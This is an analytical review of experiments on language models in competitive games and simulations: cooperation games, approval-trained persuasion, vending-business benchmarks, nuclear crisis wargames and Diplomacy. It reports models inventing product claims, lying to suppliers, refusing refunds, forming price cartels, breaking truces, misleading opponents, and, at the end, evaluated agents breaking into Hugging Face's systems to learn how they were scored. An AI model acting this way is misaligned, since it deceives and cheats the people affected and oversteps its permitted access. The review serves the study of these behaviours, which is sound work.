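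Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public-goods game with four players, each of whom starts with 100 points. A player either keeps the points or puts them all into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. Contributing 100 points returns 50 to the player and gives 50 to each of the others. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. They also ran a prisoner's dilemma, and repeated each game 100 times with each model:

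| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public-goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed almost every time, and DeepSeek-V3 already defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without explicit reasoning.

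A second experiment makes it hard to attribute the drop in cooperation to reward training. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, the ordinary model, write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 percent to 33 percent without any further training. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation by more than half. So reasoning at the time of the decision can produce most of the drop by itself, at least in GPT-4o. The comparison between models does not separate this effect from any effect of their different training.

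Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques may have inherited a zero-sum approach from poker programs, where one player's win is another's loss. Their experiments don't test this. A simpler explanation is that in a single round, keeping the points leaves a player with 50 more whatever the others do, and working through the options is likely to reveal this.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. The prompt did not suggest a goal. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pot that grew by 60 percent before being divided. In a group of seven, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Agents could join a group whose members could spend 1 token to either add 1 token to another member's total or remove 3 from it.

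| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% |

People who played an earlier version of the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They also punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often.

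The average contribution of o3-mini rose with reasoning effort across its three settings, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning means more selfishness. The evidence is thin, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview. Their other comparisons are between models that differ in company, size and training method, any of which could affect the results.

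To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with rewards for outcomes and one without, and allow both the same amount of reasoning. The rewards would also have to come from contests. Solving a math problem does not require anyone else to lose, so even a well-controlled comparison of ordinary and reasoning models would provide little evidence about the effects of training to win.

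Cooperation can also decline during play without any training. Li and Shirado put two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1 in a group for ten rounds. At first GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent, and by the end the group's overall cooperation rate was below 50 percent. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall, as social dilemma theory predicts.

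### Rewarding a model for approval

Most people who want a language model to win a contest want it to persuade customers or voters. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated three such contests. A model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. Its instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

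For each source, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the readers from short biographies, one of which belonged to Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most readers preferred, together with the reasoning that had preceded it, and threw the other away. Training minimises

L = −E[log π(m | a)]

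where a is the source, m is the winning version with its reasoning, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model would write it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether m is true. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the readers thought of each version.

El and Zou applied both methods to two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 1,024 new sources per contest. These are the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self exceeded 50 percent:

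| Contest and model | Gain, in percentage points | False or unsupported claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case left out the material, while the trained model's pitch praised the case's soft silicone, which the product description never mentions. In another, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, while the article reported at least 78.

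El and Zou present the increases as percentages of the starting rate, which makes them look larger. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's 14 percent rise in sales misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches. The paper's opening summary pairs that 14 percent with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but the two numbers come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent, which is less than the variation between repeated measurements of the same pitches.

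### How El and Zou measured deception

GPT-4o assessed each message by answering a fixed question about it and its source. For elections and social media, it judged whether the message contained a number or quantitative claim that the source did not. El and Zou call this disinformation, although it would also include a correct figure that the model writing the message had learned elsewhere. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive trade, which is an indirect test for false claims about a watch case.

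El and Zou labelled 20 messages by hand for each of their five questions. GPT-4o's answers matched theirs on 18 of the 20 for four questions, and on 16 for the question about encouraging unsafe behaviour. The agreement is reasonable, but 20 messages is a small sample for checking a measure of something that happens in 1 or 2 percent of cases.

On the remaining two questions, the share of Qwen's speeches with populist language rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent, and the share of its posts encouraging unsafe acts rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent. It is debatable whether populist phrases are a harm. El and Zou argue that such phrases oversimplify issues and set people against each other, but the question is only whether a speech uses wording such as "take back".

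Some of the results also depended on the readers. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won about as often as before or more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18 and 19 percent. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose in only one of four training runs.

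### Whether the false claims won the contests

El and Zou describe the deception as a by-product of optimising for success. In this report's terms, it could be instrumental, if the false claims persuaded readers, or incidental, if they only tended to appear in pitches that won for other reasons.

Across most runs, larger gains in winning went with larger increases in the measured problems. However, Llama became better at winning on social media while its posts contained fewer unsupported numbers. With the simpler training method, the number of Qwen's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

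To test whether a false claim helped a pitch win, researchers could delete the claim and show both versions to the same readers. If the readers still preferred the edited pitch to its rival, the pitch didn't need the claim to win. As another control, researchers could fine-tune the models on their own outputs chosen at random rather than by readers. El and Zou compare their trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other, so they can't separate the effect of rewarding approval from the effect of further training a model on its own writing, which might weaken its habits regardless of what readers preferred.

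When El and Zou showed real people pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, they chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. But neither these people nor the simulated customers could handle the watch case and find that it wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. A shop that accepts returns would give customers one way to do so.

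### Whether the conduct carries over

El and Zou tested their models only on the kind of writing they had trained them to do, so their experiment can't show whether a model that bends the truth to sell watch cases is honest elsewhere. They cite Betley and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. But those examples were harmful in themselves, whereas a contest rewards harm only if it helps the model win.

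Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about contests. In one, *Evolving Deception*, language models competed in a bidding game and revised their strategies after reflecting on earlier rounds. Without constraints, they drifted towards deception, even though honest strategies could still succeed. The deceptive strategies also worked on unfamiliar tasks, where honest ones often failed. Because the models improved through reflection, the study is evidence about competition more than about reward training.

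*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reward training on games in which some players have a hidden role and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. After training, the share of dialogues with an outright falsehood fell from 62 to 47 percent on AI-LieDar, a separate test of lying in conversation, even though the games involve deceiving other players.

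The likely reason is that outright lies are risky in these games. Other players can compare a factual claim with the record of play, and the trained models shifted toward accusations that the record couldn't refute. El and Zou's simulated customers had no such record. Training to win may therefore make a model more or less truthful depending on whether readers can check its claims, but the two projects differ in many other ways. Giving half of El and Zou's customers the original product description would test this directly.

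The drop on AI-LieDar may also overstate the improvement in honesty. A model that replaces false statements with insinuation will produce fewer outright falsehoods but may still mislead people just as often.

Longer training made the models more specialised. Beyond 180 training steps, their win rate rose from 81.1 to 85.6 percent in the games they practised, but fell from 54.4 to 44.7 percent in games kept out of training. They reused stock phrases in their speeches twice as much as before the reward training. In the unfamiliar games, 8.7 percent of their moves were in an invalid format, so part of the decline came from formatting errors rather than worse play.

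## Language models told to win

El and Zou trained their models on the pitches that won. Other researchers tell a model to win without training it further. They record its final score, but nothing that happens in the game changes the model's network, so it starts the second game exactly as it started the first.

Such a test can show how a trained model weighs a stated goal against costs that nobody mentioned. If the model takes an action that earns it $3 and costs someone else $30, and it believes the loss is real, it gives each dollar of that person's loss less than a tenth of the weight of a dollar of its own gain. The test doesn't show what the model would learn from being rewarded for its score. A model that plays fairly when told to win might learn to cheat over thousands of rewarded games, and one that cheats might learn to stop if its customers went elsewhere.

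### A vending machine and its customers

Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, built a simulated vending business to see whether a model could stay coherent while doing a simple job for a long time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), they report that each task was easy but that performance often deteriorated over long runs. They did not test how the model treated anyone.

In the second version, the model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, haggles with suppliers and answers complaints. Andon Labs tells it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year, and scores it on that balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called Arena, several models each run a machine at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

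A refund lowers the model's score, but a cheated customer's loss doesn't affect it. Such scoring is common. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that when a benchmark has a model run a business, it scores the model mainly on its cumulative financial result.

Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ended with an average of just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to the website Claude World, the Claude model listed refund avoidance among its successes in its review of the year and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been ordering from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent.

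In Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. In a message quoted by Inc., it proposed to a rival that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. It recruited Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which all date from late 2025, so these older models were willing to join a cartel even if they didn't start this one.

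Later models don't follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, tested in May, formed cartels less than its predecessors did, and that Andon Labs found none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 also earned less, which may be because it was weaker at several kinds of task rather than because it was more honest. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test whose original version asked models to draw floor plans from photographs. Lying wouldn't help a model do that.

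The deception returned in June with Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model tells a supplier about a cheaper quote that doesn't exist, and plans to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it can dictate the competitor's prices. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

### Broken truces

In July 2026, Andon Labs put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 into Arena together. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an episode in which all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

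Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20, while the others make nothing. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each seller can gain by undercutting the others, and a model that aims only to increase its own balance has no reason to keep its price up unless the others can retaliate.

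Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model refunded customers a total of $8.54 in six runs. It recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

Opus 5 finished behind Sol in Arena despite breaking truces. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes a record $11,182 to Opus 5's lies and broken deals, but that figure comes from the single-player version, which had no rival models.

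The number of broken truces is also a poor measure of harm, because the sellers and the customers have opposite interests. A price floor makes every customer pay more. A seller that undercuts it betrays its rivals but gives customers a cheaper drink. Sharing rewards helped agents preserve a common orchard, but sharing them among the sellers would strengthen the cartel, because the customers have no share.

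Refusing a refund and inventing a quote directly raise the seller's balance, so both are instrumental harm. But a refund moves money from one party to another, so refusing it mainly shows whether the model pays what it owes. Refusal would better show how much weight the model gives to others if the customer lost much more than the seller gained.

Comparisons across years also have to account for differences in skill. Many models in the first version lost track of the business before they could have run a cartel, much as agents with small networks in Gathering seldom hit their rivals. The newer models earn more and have more ways to cheat. TechFeed reports that days before these results, Anthropic described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings could be true if the model rarely lies in ordinary use but lies readily when someone tells it to do whatever it takes.

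### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of nuclear-armed states. He ran 21 games, in which each pair of models played six times and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

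The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation between the two sides' actions. A large enough lead in territory won the game outright. In games with a deadline, the side holding more territory at the end won. Fighting wore down both armies, but the rules included no penalty for civilian deaths.

One rule gave models another reason to use nuclear weapons. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon (one aimed at a military target). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values, so they could learn what escalation gained only from the prompts and from changes in territory.

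Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and strategic threats, such as threats against cities, in 76 percent. Both figures count a game if either side did it. The table counts each model separately, and its last two columns leave out the games against copies:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
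| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high because Payne's scale ranks a threat against cities above a strike on a military target. A model that made such a threat without firing anything could count as having reached tactical use.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

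Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a set of tactical strikes, and a random rule turned them into all-out attacks. Payne had added this rule, which sometimes made a nuclear-level action more severe, to represent accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted it. A model's choices are better evidence of its conduct than the outcomes the rule produced.

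Gemini made that choice in a scenario where Payne's prompt described an imminent enemy strike. Payne warned in the prompt that failure to act first meant "certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini was roughly following the prompt, so its choice is weak evidence of how it treats costs under neutral instructions.

The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. It acted more aggressively than it had announced in 70 percent of cases at the middle levels and 60 percent at the highest.

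### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 escalated to using tactical weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of games without one. In a typical game without a deadline, the furthest it went was to move these weapons forward.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it. A large enough gain would then exceed that threshold, just as it would outweigh the penalty for trampling the crop. Even then, GPT-5.2 kept some limits. It described the strikes in one attack as confined to military targets and away from population centres, before the attack accidentally became a full-scale war.

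The deadline may not have caused the change. Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, some of which threatened the player's state with destruction. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two.

*Trigger-Happy AI?* objects that Payne built a zero-sum game with no incentive to de-escalate, so the models were only following the rules. The scoring supports much of this objection, but the same rules applied when GPT-5.2 held back and lost, so they can't explain everything a model did. A game that rewards escalation is a reasonable way to test whether a model will hold back when doing so means losing, but it is a poor guide to what the model would advise in a real crisis, where both sides could lose everything.

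Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private doubts rarely reach the texts that models train on. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide evidence about language models but little about how people would behave. Their explanation is plausible, but neither they nor Payne tested it by changing a model's training data.

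Payne also gave the leaders personalities. One was cautious and worried about his image, while the other was cunning, dramatic and tolerant of risk. These characters could have made all the models more aggressive. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, which is good evidence that the models differ from each other but doesn't rule out that effect.

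### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to advance far, but they don't have to keep their promises. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model that wrote messages with a program that planned moves. It could win because of its training and planning, not because it was instructed to.

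Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples from Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and conspired with Germany to trick England. In another, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.

The disagreement depends partly on what Cicero was planning when it made each promise. A program that revises its plans can make a promise that fits its current plan and later find a better move. That could be what happened with the agreement about the troop-free area. But a revised plan can't excuse the trick on England if, as *AI Deception* maintains, Cicero never planned to keep its commitment. A few examples can disprove a claim that Cicero never made promises it didn't plan to keep, but they don't show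 how often it did.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without training on it. The models broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support another player's move or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often. They were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and rivals later.

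Some of these broken promises may be mistakes. A support order in Diplomacy works only if it matches the move the ally makes, so a player can break its word through a misunderstanding. Staying neutral is easier because it mostly means leaving someone alone, so an honest but incompetent player would show a similar pattern. Checking whether players gained territory by breaking their promises would help tell mistakes from betrayal.

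Lying is also an accepted part of Diplomacy, as bluffing is in poker. A human champion who deceives opponents in the game may be honest at work. A model's play is therefore better evidence of whether it can deceive than of whether it would deceive someone who had not agreed to play.

### Changing the instructions

An instruction to "do whatever it takes" encourages a model to treat everything that isn't forbidden as permitted. Anthropic used milder wording when it had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its office for about a month in 2025. The prompt printed in *Project Vend* told the model to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. But the shop had real customers and used an older model than the simulation, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording.

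Whether a model takes part can depend on how the question is framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. If that country launches them, it destroys the other and wins without any risk of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game, though that doesn't mean they all chose to launch.

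*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varies single sentences in its prompts, such as one describing a threat as existential or one specifying the type of weapon. This measures the effect of wording better than comparing whole scenarios does, as long as one version of the prompt omits the sentence. In the part of the benchmark on subjects other than escalation, every prompt contains one of two added phrases, so there is no neutral version for comparison.

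Telling Llama 2 to be moral made little difference to its behavior in the MACHIAVELLI story games, but a model that can plan a year of business may respond differently.

The vending simulation would allow a much clearer test. Andon Labs could give the same model four prompts: the current wording, one that asks only for a high balance, one that adds a duty to pay valid refunds, and one that adds a warning that lies to suppliers count as failures. If the sentence about refunds made the model pay them, the model had probably assumed it could refuse because the prompt didn't rule that out. Its owner could easily fix that by adding the sentence, though only for the harm the sentence mentions. If the model still refused despite the instruction, the problem would be disobedience.

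Varying the amount at stake would tell us even more. A model that pays a $3 refund but refuses a $300 one gives the customer's interests some weight, and the amount at which it stops paying would show roughly how much.

### Whether the models thought it was real

According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models in the July vending runs knew that they were in a simulation and that their rivals were AI systems, although human names hid which model ran which machine. A simulated customer loses nothing when a model refuses a refund. A model that understands this and plays to win may be no more dishonest than a person who bluffs at cards.

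That defence works only if the model can reliably tell a simulation from a real shop. An agent that runs a real business also reads its customers' complaints as text, and if it mistakes them for part of a test, real people lose money. But a model may also behave better than usual if it suspects someone is checking its honesty, so test results could make it look worse or better than it is in use. To find out which, researchers could keep the task the same, vary how realistic it looks, and ask the model afterwards whether it believed the task was real.

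Striking transcripts may also be rare. TechFeed puts a single vending run at 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so even a scrupulous model might write one ugly email in a year of trading. Counts such as Fable 5's cartels in 9 of 12 runs are better evidence than quotations, but they need a point of comparison. If Opus 5 made 100 truces and broke 11, it was more reliable than a model that made two and broke both. Its $8.54 in refunds also means little without the amount that customers had asked for and were owed.

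In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how they were scored. In pursuing a score, they appear to have harmed a real company outside the test. One incident can't show how often this happens, or whether the agents' training, their instructions or the test itself was the main cause.
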